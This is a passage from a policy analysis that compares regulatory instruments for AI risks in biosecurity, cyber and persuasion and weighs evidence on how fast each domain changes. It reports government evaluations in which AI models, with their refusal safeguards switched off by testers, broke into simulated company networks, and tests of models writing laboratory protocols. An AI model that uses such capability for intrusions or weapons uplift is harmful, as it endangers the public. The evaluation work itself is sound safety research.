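The evidence for management-based rules is encouraging but weak, and comes mainly from three US programmes. After meat processors began writing hygiene plans, Salmonella fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illness from seven bacteria that US health authorities track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But the Department of Agriculture introduced limits on Salmonella alongside the planning requirement, so the plans may not be the only cause of these declines.

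For chemical accidents, Coglianese and Lazer cite a 40% fall in the industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997. But the workplace safety agency adopted its planning rule in 1992 and the environmental agency followed in 1996, so half of that decade came before either rule. In Massachusetts, firms reduced their use of toxic chemicals by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and toxic emissions fell by 87%. Emissions also fell more than average in many other New England states, even though they had no comparable programme.

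Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. Some later studies support the figures, including one by Lori Bennear (2007), which linked state planning laws to lower toxic pollution. None of this evidence compares management-based rules with the alternatives in the same industry. It suggests that planning duties can work where the theory recommends them, but not that they work better there than a prescribed technique or a performance test would.

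### Is AI too varied for fixed rules?

In 2025 Coglianese and Colton Crum, a computer scientist, applied the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that fixed rules cannot be the main way to regulate AI, because the technology is too varied and changes too fast. It is used for film recommendations, cancer screening and self-driving cars. Even systems built for the same purpose can differ in internal structure, training data and the objective engineers set, and developers keep updating them.

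Coglianese and Crum's example of a rule that fails to achieve its aim is a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, which correlate with race, and a blunt ban could stop developers from checking whether it does. They would instead make firms document what each system is for, list the ways it could fail, test it with mock attacks and open their records to regulators or outside auditors. These duties would be more demanding where the possible harm is greater.

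This is mostly an argument for a single framework. In an earlier essay, The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese makes a point similar to the matching claim, calling it "axiomatic" that regulation must vary with the problem, but proposes one type of rule under which each firm writes a different plan. The more varied AI's risks are, the stronger the case for that type of rule.

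The argument is less persuasive when a law covers only the largest developers of general-purpose models, a handful of companies that build similar products in similar ways. Officials could probably write more specific rules for them than for everyone who uses AI, at least until the technology changed. Coglianese and Crum would reply that general-purpose models are the hardest case, because people can use them for almost anything.

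They make an exception for narrow, well-defined tasks and for AI inside a larger system that officials can test. For example, officials can test an AI-assisted brake the same way they test any other brake. They also accept some specific rules alongside the planning duty, such as requiring chatbots to answer requests for self-harm instructions with crisis line details.

This exception supports matching tools to domains only a little, because each of the three domains includes some tasks with clear tests and some without. An inspector could send a DNA supplier disguised orders for known dangerous sequences and count how many its software catches. Inspectors could also plant flaws in code to test a program that scans for known vulnerabilities, and anyone can check whether a synthetic video carries a label. But no simple test can show whether a general-purpose model would help a novice build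 a weapon, or whether it manipulates people over months of conversation. The availability of clear tests therefore varies at least as much within domains as between them. It would support different rules for whole domains if most of the danger in one domain had to pass through a testable task and most of the danger in another did not.

Economic theory supports the matching claim somewhat better. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* models an economy in which several sectors adopt a risky new technology while society learns how dangerous it is. Firms adopt it inefficiently because they don't bear all the damage. Regulating every sector alike helps but generally doesn't fully correct the problem. However, the sectors in the model are industries, and one industry can face biological, cyber and persuasion risks at once.

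### Paper plans and weak regulators

A planning rule leaves much of the work to firms that may not want to do it. They can write plans that look complete but change nothing, falsify records, or leave out hazards that an inspector is unlikely to notice. Such omissions undermine the main reason for using a planning rule, because officials rely on firms' expertise to find hidden hazards, which are also the easiest to leave out.

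Early experience with food plans supports this concern. The US Food and Drug Administration could visit each fish processor only once a year and examine only one product line. In about half of the visits, that line was not running, so inspectors only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated it.

More inspectors did not solve the problem. The Department of Agriculture keeps staff in every meat plant it oversees, yet when it reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the firm had not fully analysed its hazards. The resident inspectors could tell whether a plant was following its plan but not whether the plan was good enough. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected that reviewing all the plans would take up to five more years.

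As remedies, Coglianese and Lazer suggest that regulators approve plans in advance, as Canada does for fish, protect employees who report false records, or use private auditors, though these may go easy on the clients who pay them. Coglianese and Crum agree that without continuing oversight some firms will only "go through the motions", and they want regulators or other outsiders to audit the plans.

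The remaining defence of planning duties is that, even if imperfect, they may do more good than requiring a technique that suits few firms or a test that nobody can run. This is reasonable, but regulators would still need skilled staff. Coglianese and Lazer concede that officials who cannot write a good standard may also struggle to recognise good management. For example, an agency that cannot define manipulation will have trouble judging a company's plan to prevent it.

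### Building revision into a rule

Management-based rules let firms adapt, while adaptive regulation changes the rule itself through scheduled reviews, triggers for change and duties to gather evidence. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) divides the process into four parts: officials observe how the rule performs, a trigger prompts them to reconsider it, they revise it through a set procedure, and institutions learn from the results.

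Governments have promised to review rules in light of new evidence far more often than they have done it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 US initiatives for revisiting rules. Only five combined an advance commitment to reconsider a rule from scratch with a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. Some agencies changed rules without finding out how the old ones had worked. The highway safety agency published studies of its past rules, but its staff could not recall anyone using those studies to change a rule. Six of the initiatives were promises of a review every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any of those reviews took place.

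Of the five, the most developed deals with air pollution. US law requires a new scientific review of each major air quality standard every five years, and for fine particles Congress also paid for research timed to inform the reviews. The particle standard at first reflected concern about visible smoke. As studies traced the harm to smaller particles, officials changed it to cover those under 10 micrometres and later added limits for those under 2.5. But the reviews ran late, and several began only after lawsuits.

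Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, partly blame the way the US government organises reviews. It almost always asks the agency that issued a rule to review that rule in isolation, mainly for relevance and cost. Such reviews can improve a single rule in a narrow sense but are poorly suited to learning across rules and agencies. Separate regimes for biosecurity, cyber and persuasion would have the same problem unless somebody compared their results.

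Some proposals try to save time by deciding more in advance. An article in JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, recommends laws whose duties apply automatically when AI has specified effects. This avoids the wait for a new bill, but lawmakers have to choose the trigger before they know what they will face. *Evidence-First Regulation* would attach to a rule both a plan for what officials must measure after the rule takes effect and a table of the value judgements that no data can settle. The line between persuasion and manipulation is at least partly such a judgement.

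Regulators could also limit the speed of change. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by using it and by waiting. In the model, an adaptive cap on how much the technology can grow in a given period offers the best worst-case guarantee, however the learning happens. This favours using the same type of instrument in every domain, since officials would not need to know how learning works in each one. But they would need to measure growth, and there is no agreed unit for the power to persuade.

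Frequent revision burdens the people who must comply. Reeve Bull, in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error*, supports experiments in regulation but notes that people need some stability to plan. Hurwitz and Manne, in *Regulating into Uncertainty*, list legal obstacles in the United States. Courts might find a rule arbitrary if it rests openly on uncertain information, a rule that changes with future events might violate due process, and agencies would need even wider powers than they have. Schrepel fears that letting officials alter a rule at will invites arbitrary enforcement. Even *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), which recommends adaptive governance, lists insufficient oversight among its risks. Separate regimes would add to the burden, because a company subject to three rules, each revised once a year on its own timetable, would face a change every four months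 on average.

Even a broad rule can need revision, as Schrepel shows with the European Union's AI Act. The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by purpose, such as education or law enforcement, and set duties according to the risk of each. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a single model could suggest a diagnosis, write a story and produce software. Legislators had to add a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with duties that depend on capability thresholds. This was fairly easy only because the Act had not yet passed. The episode is evidence against any form of matching that assigns each AI system to one domain, but not against rules for particular activities such as selling DNA.

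### How much changes while officials revise a rule

A simple calculation shows why pace matters. Suppose a rule becomes outdated today and its replacement takes effect in $L$ months. If the relevant capability doubles every $D$ months, it will meanwhile grow by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

During a revision lag of 24 months, a capability that doubles every 6 months grows 16-fold, while one that doubles every 24 months grows only twofold. The table also shows lags of 6 months and five years.

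| Doubling time | 6-month lag | 24-month lag | 60-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2-fold | 16-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 24 months | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 5.7-fold |

If officials want to replace a rule before the capability more than doubles, they have 24 months in the slow case and 6 in the fast one. These numbers are invented, and a 16-fold rise in a capability does not necessarily mean 16 times the harm. Defenders may also improve. If attackers' capability doubles every 6 months and defenders' every 8, then in two years attackers' capability grows 16-fold and defenders' 8-fold, so the attackers' relative advantage only doubles.

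As AI capabilities grow, a list of forbidden techniques loses more of its effect than a rule that requires firms either to update their own plans or to achieve a result that stays desirable when methods change. Fast change is therefore a reason either to revise rules quickly or to write less specific ones.

A short lag in updating rules is not always good, because a procedure that lets officials strengthen a rule in six months may let their successors gut it just as fast. Rules change with politics as well as with evidence, as The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) observes of the debate over revising the AI Act, in which campaigners warned against weakening the Act under American pressure.

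### Predictions for four kinds of domain

By combining the theory of search regimes with the theory of instruments, we can predict which rules suit which domain. The predictions below are inferences, and none of the works discussed here makes them in this form. They assume that rapid change makes prescribed techniques obsolete, and that experts in a coherent domain can give officials an agreed measure of success.

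| | Coherent: experts share questions and measures | Fragmented: experts disagree about what to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Detailed technology-based or performance-based rules, reviewed every few years | Management-based rules, with funding for shared measures |
| Fast | Performance-based rules, with tests that an expert body can update within months | Management-based rules, incident reporting and liability, with frequent reviews and few fixed lists |

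The type of instrument depends more on how coherent a domain's risks are than on how fast they change. Faster change mostly means more frequent reviews and no detailed prescriptions, whereas fragmented risks call for plans instead of tests. If the three domains differ only in pace, a single framework with different review dates could serve them all. The stronger form of the matching claim holds only if at least one domain is coherent and another is fragmented.

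The assumption about measures can also be wrong. Chemical engineers may agree on what makes a plant explode, but disasters are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence that a particular plant is safe, and there is no laboratory test for safe handling. A coherent domain with rare catastrophes may therefore also need management-based rules.

### Severity, irreversibility, checkpoints and free speech

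Other differences between risks, such as severity, might matter more than pace and coherence. Coglianese and Crum suggest asking what is the worst that could happen because of an AI system. In their examples, a film recommender might lead customers to cancel their subscriptions, while a robotic pizza delivery car could cause road accidents. In their scheme, a worse possible outcome justifies stricter duties of the same type, such as more frequent monitoring or official approval of the firm's plan.

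Extreme severity can change the type of instrument needed as well. Incident reporting and liability are predicted to suit fast and fragmented domains, but they offer little protection if the first serious incident is a pandemic. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default but treats extreme risks separately. Officials should first specify the possible catastrophe and then plan for scenarios in which it occurs, because learning from it afterwards would be too late.

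Officials also have less room to learn by experience when harms are irreversible. Gans (2024) shows in an economic model that if regulators discover AI's harms mainly by watching people use it, faster adoption generally makes sense because the harms come to light sooner. The case is stronger when society can reverse the adoption. By the same reasoning, it is weaker for anything that nobody can recall, such as an engineered virus or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, likewise urge governments to keep as many options open as possible in case AI transforms society. These arguments apply whether or not experts in the domain agree with one another.

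A physical checkpoint conflicts most directly with the predictions. A meat processor's plan centres on the points where it can control contamination, and the sale of synthetic DNA is a similar point for biosecurity. Compulsory screening there is a technology-based rule, and it can be worthwhile even if the science is moving fast in many directions, provided that attackers still have to buy their DNA from a supplier who screens. The checkpoint makes screening attractive, although the pace of the science still matters for updating the list of dangerous sequences.

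Rights can rule out an instrument that would otherwise fit. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, argues that in the United States the First Amendment, which protects free speech, severely limits formal regulation of information sectors such as social media, and gives this as one reason to prefer soft law in those sectors. The limit would apply to many rules on persuasion even if researchers could measure manipulation perfectly and the technology stopped changing. A rule on persuasion that is lawful in one country may also be unlawful in another.

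If biosecurity and persuasion risks changed equally fast and were equally fragmented, the table would prescribe the same instruments for both, even though DNA suppliers would still offer a checkpoint that chatbots lack, and freedom of speech would still protect much persuasion but not the sale of a toxin. Different rules for the two domains are therefore not evidence that pace or coherence should decide the instrument. A fair test would compare risks that are alike in severity, reversibility, checkpoints and legal protection, and such pairs are hard to find. Pace and coherence may matter mainly for how specific a rule should be and how often officials should revise it, after other considerations have settled what kind of rule it is.

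### Gaps that firms create on purpose

The explanations above attribute the gap between law and technology to speed. *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* (Nelson, 2025) contends that companies also create such gaps deliberately, because avoiding regulation is part of how they make money. For example, Uber entered American markets where the law on alternatives to taxis was undefined. Ridesharing companies then argued that their technology put them in a new category, outside existing taxi rules.

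The results varied from place to place. In Utah, Uber and Lyft drivers faced tickets and large fines until the companies met state requirements such as background checks and insurance. New York's long-standing system of taxi licences gave officials legal grounds to resist Uber for a time. Existing law and officials' willingness to use it probably explain these differences better than the pace of technological change, since the technology was much the same everywhere.

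Nelson expects similar behaviour from AI companies and recommends, among other things, applying existing laws. Where an existing law fits, regulators can act without waiting for rules to be revised. In 2024, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission used its ordinary powers against companies that deceived people with AI tools.

Evidence from one industry cannot show how much of the gap in AI law comes from deliberate evasion and how much from new technology. The two are hard to separate because a company's claim to be in a new category is more plausible when its technology really is new. If evasion is a large part of the problem, dividing AI rules by domain could make it worse. A company that sells a tool for writing targeted emails could call it a marketing product under the persuasion rules, even if its customers used it mainly to steal passwords. Lawmakers who want separate rules could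 reduce this risk by basing duties on how people use a tool, whatever its maker calls it.

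## Observation: how fast and how coherently the three domains are changing

Matching rules to how fast and how coherently a domain is changing makes sense only if biosecurity, cyber and persuasion differ in those respects. The evidence consists of published research, AI model capabilities and reported harmful incidents. No study seems to have compared all three domains on the same indicators, so any comparison has to combine figures collected by different people for different purposes.

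Comparing the three domains on shared indicators would be feasible. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared five branches of AI research on twelve indicators, using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences. They found, for example, that companies drive much of the research on web search, while industry collaboration in machine learning has shrunk. But branches of AI have their own conferences, so it is fairly easy to tell which papers belong to each. Risk domains have no such boundaries, so a paper on AI-written phishing emails could count towards cyber, persuasion or both.

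### Counting AI safety papers

AI safety research overlaps with all three domains but does not coincide with any of them. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, found about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, output grew by 315% over that period, or about 33% a year, but made up only 2% of AI research. Roytburg and Miller counted 510 safety and ethics papers at major conferences in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024, an increase of about 38% a year. Some of that increase probably reflects the general growth of AI conferences.

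These rates depend on how the analyst defines the field. AI safety has no authoritative journal and no standard category in research databases, so ETO wrote its own definition, had staff label articles by it and trained software to imitate their choices. The definition covers research on making AI systems do what their makers intend with few side effects. It excludes the use of AI to detect computer intrusions, and would exclude an article on how widespread AI might destabilise governments. Much of the work on cyber and persuasion risks is therefore not counted. CSET, the research centre that runs the observatory, calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all". Its own study covered three technical topics (robustness, interpretability and ways of teaching models what people want), none of which corresponds to a risk domain.

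Evidence on coherence is sensitive to similar choices. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations in safety and ethics stay within one camp, whereas chance alone would keep about 50% within two camps of similar size. The divide may be less sharp than 83.1% suggests, because 51% of the authors in their network, which includes only people with at least two papers, had written work that matched keywords from both camps. The calculation probably left these mixed authors out or assigned them to a side, since the published percentages for each camp and for the whole network are exactly consistent with every author belonging to one camp or the other.

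*What holds AI safety together?*, a smaller study posted by two doctoral students in social science, suggests a more unified field. It maps co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers and finds more than 95% of the researchers in one connected network. However, the students chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists, to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. Commenters replied that a single fellowship programme had contributed to about 185 papers. Connection is also a weak test of coherence, since a few people changing employers can link two groups that otherwise ignore each other. The post describes the field as a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge and money but keep their autonomy.

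### Disinformation research has few meeting points

*Multiplex coupling* (Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano, 2026) examined coherence in more detail for part of the persuasion domain. It mapped research on disinformation, which usually means false information spread deliberately, by linking papers that cite the same earlier works and, separately, papers that share keywords. Software then sorted the papers into 16 "roots", groups that draw on the same literature, and 28 "themes", groups that cover the same topics.

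The earlier work that disinformation papers build on largely divides by academic discipline. Some papers build on studies of fake news around the 2016 US presidential election, and others on computer science methods for detecting false stories. Journalism scholars, historians of propaganda and philosophers who ask what disinformation is also have their own literatures. Papers that cite the same works are only slightly more likely than random pairs to share topics (correlation 0.08).

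Aria and colleagues found something similar in management studies and explainable AI (methods for showing why a model gave a particular answer), so what looks like severe fragmentation may not be unusual. They also counted the themes that papers from several roots shared, and checked whether these themes still appeared when they changed how many similar papers each paper was linked to.

| Field | Correlation between shared references and shared topics | Themes where several roots meet | Meeting points that survived the check |
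|---|---|---|---|
| Management studies | 0.17 | 12 | 10 |
| Explainable AI | 0.04 | 13 | 6 |
| Disinformation | 0.08 | 8 | 1 |

Measured by the correlation, disinformation research is no more divided than a technical branch of AI. It stands out because its disciplines so rarely share a stable subject. The three collections come from different databases with different kinds of keywords, so small differences between them mean little. The only shared subject that lasted is the regulation of online platforms, including the European Union's Digital Services Act, which connects work on detecting fake news with economic and legal scholarship. Unlike the French restrictions on stem cell research, this law may have brought separate groups together by giving them something to discuss.

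The map is less reliable than the list of disciplines suggests. The search found 2,753 works with "disinformation" in the title, but only 1,521 were analysed, mostly because the others were not journal articles or had no usable references in the database. The search also missed papers whose titles used "propaganda", "misinformation" or "persuasion" instead. The grouping software starts from a random order, so its results vary between runs. Agreement between single runs was only 0.53 for roots and 0.41 for themes, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

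Aria and colleagues reduced this problem by combining 20 runs into a consensus. Across the three fields, repeated consensus groupings agreed at 0.82 to 0.94 for roots and 0.76 to 0.80 for themes. But in disinformation research, changing the number of linked papers lowered agreement to 0.43 for roots and 0.28 for themes. The broad finding that researchers in different disciplines read different literatures is therefore more reliable than the number of roots or which group any one paper falls into. It is also weak evidence about AI specifically, since the theme that includes large language models and generative AI contains 74 of the 1,521 papers.

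### Biosecurity and cyber research: the search terms decide the size

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent map of research on AI and biosecurity. Studies of biosecurity in general give different estimates of the field's size. Mulakoli, Gesaka and Mbataru (2026), in *Global trends in bioterrorism and biosecurity research publications (1997–2025)*, found 1,222 papers by requiring both a term for biological attack and a term for protection. A Chinese study, *基于文献计量的生物安全研究趋势及热点评估*, included 13,108 articles from 2004 to 2024, and its recent topics include coronaviruses and a species of mosquito.

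The word "biosecurity" covers several activities, including keeping pests and animal diseases off farms. *Discovering topics and trends in biosecurity law research* (2025) sorted 559 articles into nine topics, one of which was agricultural management. A count of all "biosecurity" papers would therefore be a poor measure of work on engineered pathogens.

Mulakoli and colleagues describe research output as highly event-driven. It peaked at 112 papers in 2004, after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and has stayed between 28 and 41 a year since 2017. These counts track how much attention people pay to biological attack. The underlying science can move quickly while attention is flat, so the counts could make biosecurity look slower than it is. Bonaccorsi's growth rates for fields such as human genetics are closer to what a regulator would want to know. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Laboratory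 biosafety*, found limited collaboration between institutions, which is at most weak evidence about the coherence of research on deliberate misuse.

Cyber research is larger and easier to find, but the counts also vary. *Advancing Cybersecurity Through Machine Learning* (2025) analyses 3,712 journal articles from 2016 to January 2025. *Bibliometric Analysis of Publication in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers a similar subject over a longer period, 2002 to 2025, but includes only 1,296 publications from another database. The larger study excluded conference papers, a main outlet for computer scientists.

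ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* groups papers by their citations and wording, and finds 84 clusters that involve both subjects. Eight of them had at least 1,000 new articles in five years and had grown faster than 90% of all research clusters. The fastest-growing deals with the security and safety of language models, and the largest with training a shared model without pooling everyone's data. These topics are more about protecting AI systems and private data than about attacks that people carry out with AI. It is unclear whether 84 clusters is a sign of divergence without a count made in the same way for biology or persuasion.

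Publication data therefore cannot show which domains are changing faster. They are somewhat better evidence of coherence, but only for disinformation, and only compared with two fields that nobody proposes to regulate in this way.

### Cyber tasks that double in length

Tests of AI models are more direct evidence of pace because they track what an attacker could do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures cyber ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete alone. Each task involves finding and exploiting weaknesses in a self-contained system. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, and AISI has timed people on over a third of them. It calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, this was 16 minutes.

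In November 2025 AISI estimated that task length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. Data from METR, a non-profit research group, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. If officials took 24 months to replace an outdated rule, task length would grow 8-fold in that time if it doubled every 8 months, and about 34-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

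The drop in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 may not all be acceleration. The newer estimate starts in late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared, whereas the earlier one seems to include models from 2023. The newer estimate also relies on few models, although leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of them, so the test can hardly distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

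AISI also restricts how much text a model may process on each task, because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a task length. The limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what a well-funded attacker could do with them.

To get round the shortage of hard tasks, AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the two OpenAI models in its title broke into a better-protected network in every completed run, by routes that AISI had not deliberately planted. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, failed every time. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the result shows what the models can do, which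 may be more than the public could get from them.

This kind of progress led the cyber agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to warn in June 2026 that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations.

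AISI found that recent models that anyone can download perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A rule limiting who can use the most capable models would therefore delay wider access to these abilities by months, unless it also covered downloadable models.

### Why biology and persuasion have no doubling time

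AI's abilities in biology have also grown quickly, but AISI measures them on a different kind of scale. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with people who have doctorates or similar experience on open-ended biology questions. The experts scored 38%. The best models scored about 23% in 2022, passed the experts in 2024 and scored up to about 61% in 2025. In relative terms, they went from 40% below the experts' score to as much as 60% above it.

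A score like this cannot exceed 100%, so even a perfect model could improve on 61% only by a factor of 1.6, and the score would flatten even if the underlying ability kept growing. The length of a cyber task has no such limit, at least until the testers run out of long tasks. Comparing a doubling time for cyber with a percentage for biology therefore cannot show which domain is moving faster.

AISI also tests whether models can write instructions for laboratory work. Graders use a ten-point scale, on which a score below 5 means an essential component is missing. Scientists have carried out some of the procedures to check the grades. Models first produced feasible instructions in late 2024. By 2025 they could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that genetic engineers use, but still struggled to put the pieces in the right order. These results cover models released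 up to October 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do. They measure advice and design, but a biological attack would also require someone to do the physical work.

Persuasion has no comparable trend. AISI reports that models are becoming more persuasive, but it gives no doubling time, and researchers lack a unit that would support one. The usual measure is the shift in people's stated opinions, which depends on the issue and the audience as well as the model. For example, a person may have no firm view on an obscure tax but a lifelong one on abortion. Researchers could repeat one experiment with each new model, using the same issues and similar participants, but people's starting opinions might drift between rounds. The experiment would also measure short-run changes in opinion, which are only part of what a regulator fears.

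### Falling costs affect all three domains

Price is one measure of the pace of change in every domain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

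This trend somewhat supports the single-framework view, because it comes from the technology rather than from any one domain. But its effects probably differ by domain. Someone who tries to break into 10,000 companies or hold a million political conversations has to pay for each attempt, so cheaper models allow many more attempts. Someone who wants to grow a pathogen has to obtain materials and equipment and learn to handle them, and cheaper models help little with that. The estimate also measures only how quickly a fixed level of ability becomes cheaper, and the most capable current model may remain expensive.

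### What regulators can learn from incidents

Incident reports show what people do with AI in practice, which tests cannot. The record of cyber incidents is growing quickly. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

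The evidence of rapid change is best in cyber, yet the advice to install updates and use a second form of login has so far remained sound. Fast progress in attack methods does not necessarily make a defensive rule outdated, though it does give companies less time to comply.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

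Breach reports are an imperfect measure of AI's contribution. People think many of the Japanese cases involved AI, but a victim can rarely tell whether a person or a program wrote the attack. The number of reports also depends on when companies notice breaches and decide to notify the regulator. A flaw in one widely used product could produce hundreds of reports, and publicity could encourage companies to report breaches they would once have ignored. The eightfold rise in reports is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show that AI-assisted crime rose eightfold.

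Even so, counts of this size are useful to a regulator. If breaches were independent, chance would typically move a count of 830 by about 29 (its square root), or 3.5%. A new rule that cut breaches by a fifth would be visible within weeks. Counts vary more when breaches share a cause, though, and officials would still need a comparison group to show that the rule caused the drop.

Biological attacks are too rare for this kind of learning. There seems to be no public record of an attack to which AI made a confirmed and significant contribution. Attacks without AI are also few. Mulakoli and colleagues mention a cult in Oregon that gave more than 750 people food poisoning in 1984, the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five, and the experiments of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Hoaxes and threats have been more common, with 47 involving anthrax in the United States between 1992 and early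 1999.

A clean record says little about a rare danger. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

ChatGPT appeared about four years ago. If AI-assisted biological attacks occurred at a rate of one in 50 years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be $e^{-0.08}$, or 92%. Even at a rate of three every four years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. Four years without an attack are therefore consistent with safeguards that work or do nothing, and with a risk that most governments would find intolerable.

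A biological incident can also be hard to recognise. Soviet officials blamed a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 on contaminated meat, and outsiders disputed the cause until the 1990s, when Russia acknowledged that the anthrax came from a military facility. Biosecurity officials therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as suspicious DNA orders, laboratory accidents and tests of AI models. Test results have led companies to act without an incident. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

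Influence operations (organised attempts to sway opinion under a false identity) are probably much more common than biological attacks but easier to hide. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had disrupted five covert operations that used its models, with links to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. None seemed to have gained much of an audience by using the models. This is useful evidence of how people tried to use AI at the time, but OpenAI could see only its own customers, and the operations that investigators find may be the clumsy ones.

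The larger difficulty is that discovering an influence operation does not reveal its effect. A company that finds its data for sale knows it has been breached, but a voter who has read a thousand fake comments may not know that they were fake or whether they had any effect. Investigators can count accounts and posts, but they can seldom tell how many people changed their minds. Regulators could therefore collect thousands of cases without learning which rules reduce manipulation. Laws that require companies to report incidents would help most where someone can recognise an incident and judge its severity.

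### A profile of each domain

The table combines this evidence with what is known about institutions. Each entry is a judgement, with the confidence in its supporting evidence given in brackets.

| | Biosecurity | Cyber | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Fast growth in AI's knowledge and advice, rate unknown (medium) | Fast, with task length doubling in months (high) | Increasing, rate unknown (low) |
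| Coherence | Shared laboratory science, but disagreement about what AI adds (low) | Shared tests of attack skills, many separate research topics (low) | Separate disciplines, but a common experimental method (medium) |
| Maturity | Developed for laboratories in rich countries, undeveloped for AI (medium) | Developed norms and agencies, with tests that wear out quickly (medium) | Undeveloped (medium) |
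| Fragmented authority | High, especially between countries (medium) | High (medium) | Probably high (low) |

The entries for pace differ mainly in how well anyone has measured it. General-purpose models are improving in all three domains, and the evidence here doesn't show that change is slow in persuasion or biology. The missing doubling times reflect a lack of measurement, so they don't justify long intervals between reviews.

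Biosecurity is unusual in combining old institutions with weak preparation. Mulakoli and colleagues describe European laboratories with professional bodies and international standards, but also countries in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia with uneven rules and too few trained staff. In one US survey they cite, only 43% of emergency physicians and 21% of primary care physicians felt well prepared for a biological attack. Because pathogens can cross borders, the least prepared country may matter more than the average one.

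Cyber has agencies that publish regular assessments, such as NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, and companies generally know what good practice is. Its weakness is that its measures don't last long, since models can master a test soon after it is finished. Responsibility is also spread out, at least among US federal departments. In persuasion, the rating for authority is mostly inferred from the number of bodies with some claim to the subject, including election authorities, media regulators, consumer protection agencies and the platforms.

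Regulatory theory suggested that coherence should influence the type of instrument more than pace does, but the evidence on coherence is the weakest. If the entries are right, cyber comes closest to being both fast-changing and coherent, which would suit performance tests that an expert body updates within months. Duties on companies to analyse their own risks would suit persuasion. Biosecurity is harder to match to one type of instrument. Experts largely agree on how to handle a dangerous microbe, which would allow detailed rules for laboratories and DNA suppliers, but they disagree about how much a chatbot or a protein design tool helps someone to make one.

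## Experiments: what AI adds to biological, cyber and persuasion risk, and how well it can be measured

Experiments can settle part of that disagreement by comparing what people achieve with AI to what similar people achieve without it. They also matter for the choice of oversight tool, because an experiment that measured AI's contribution to a harm could in principle become a test that every new model would have to pass under a performance-based rule. But researchers in the three domains measure quite different things, and only some of those measurements could support such a test.

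### Novices in the laboratory

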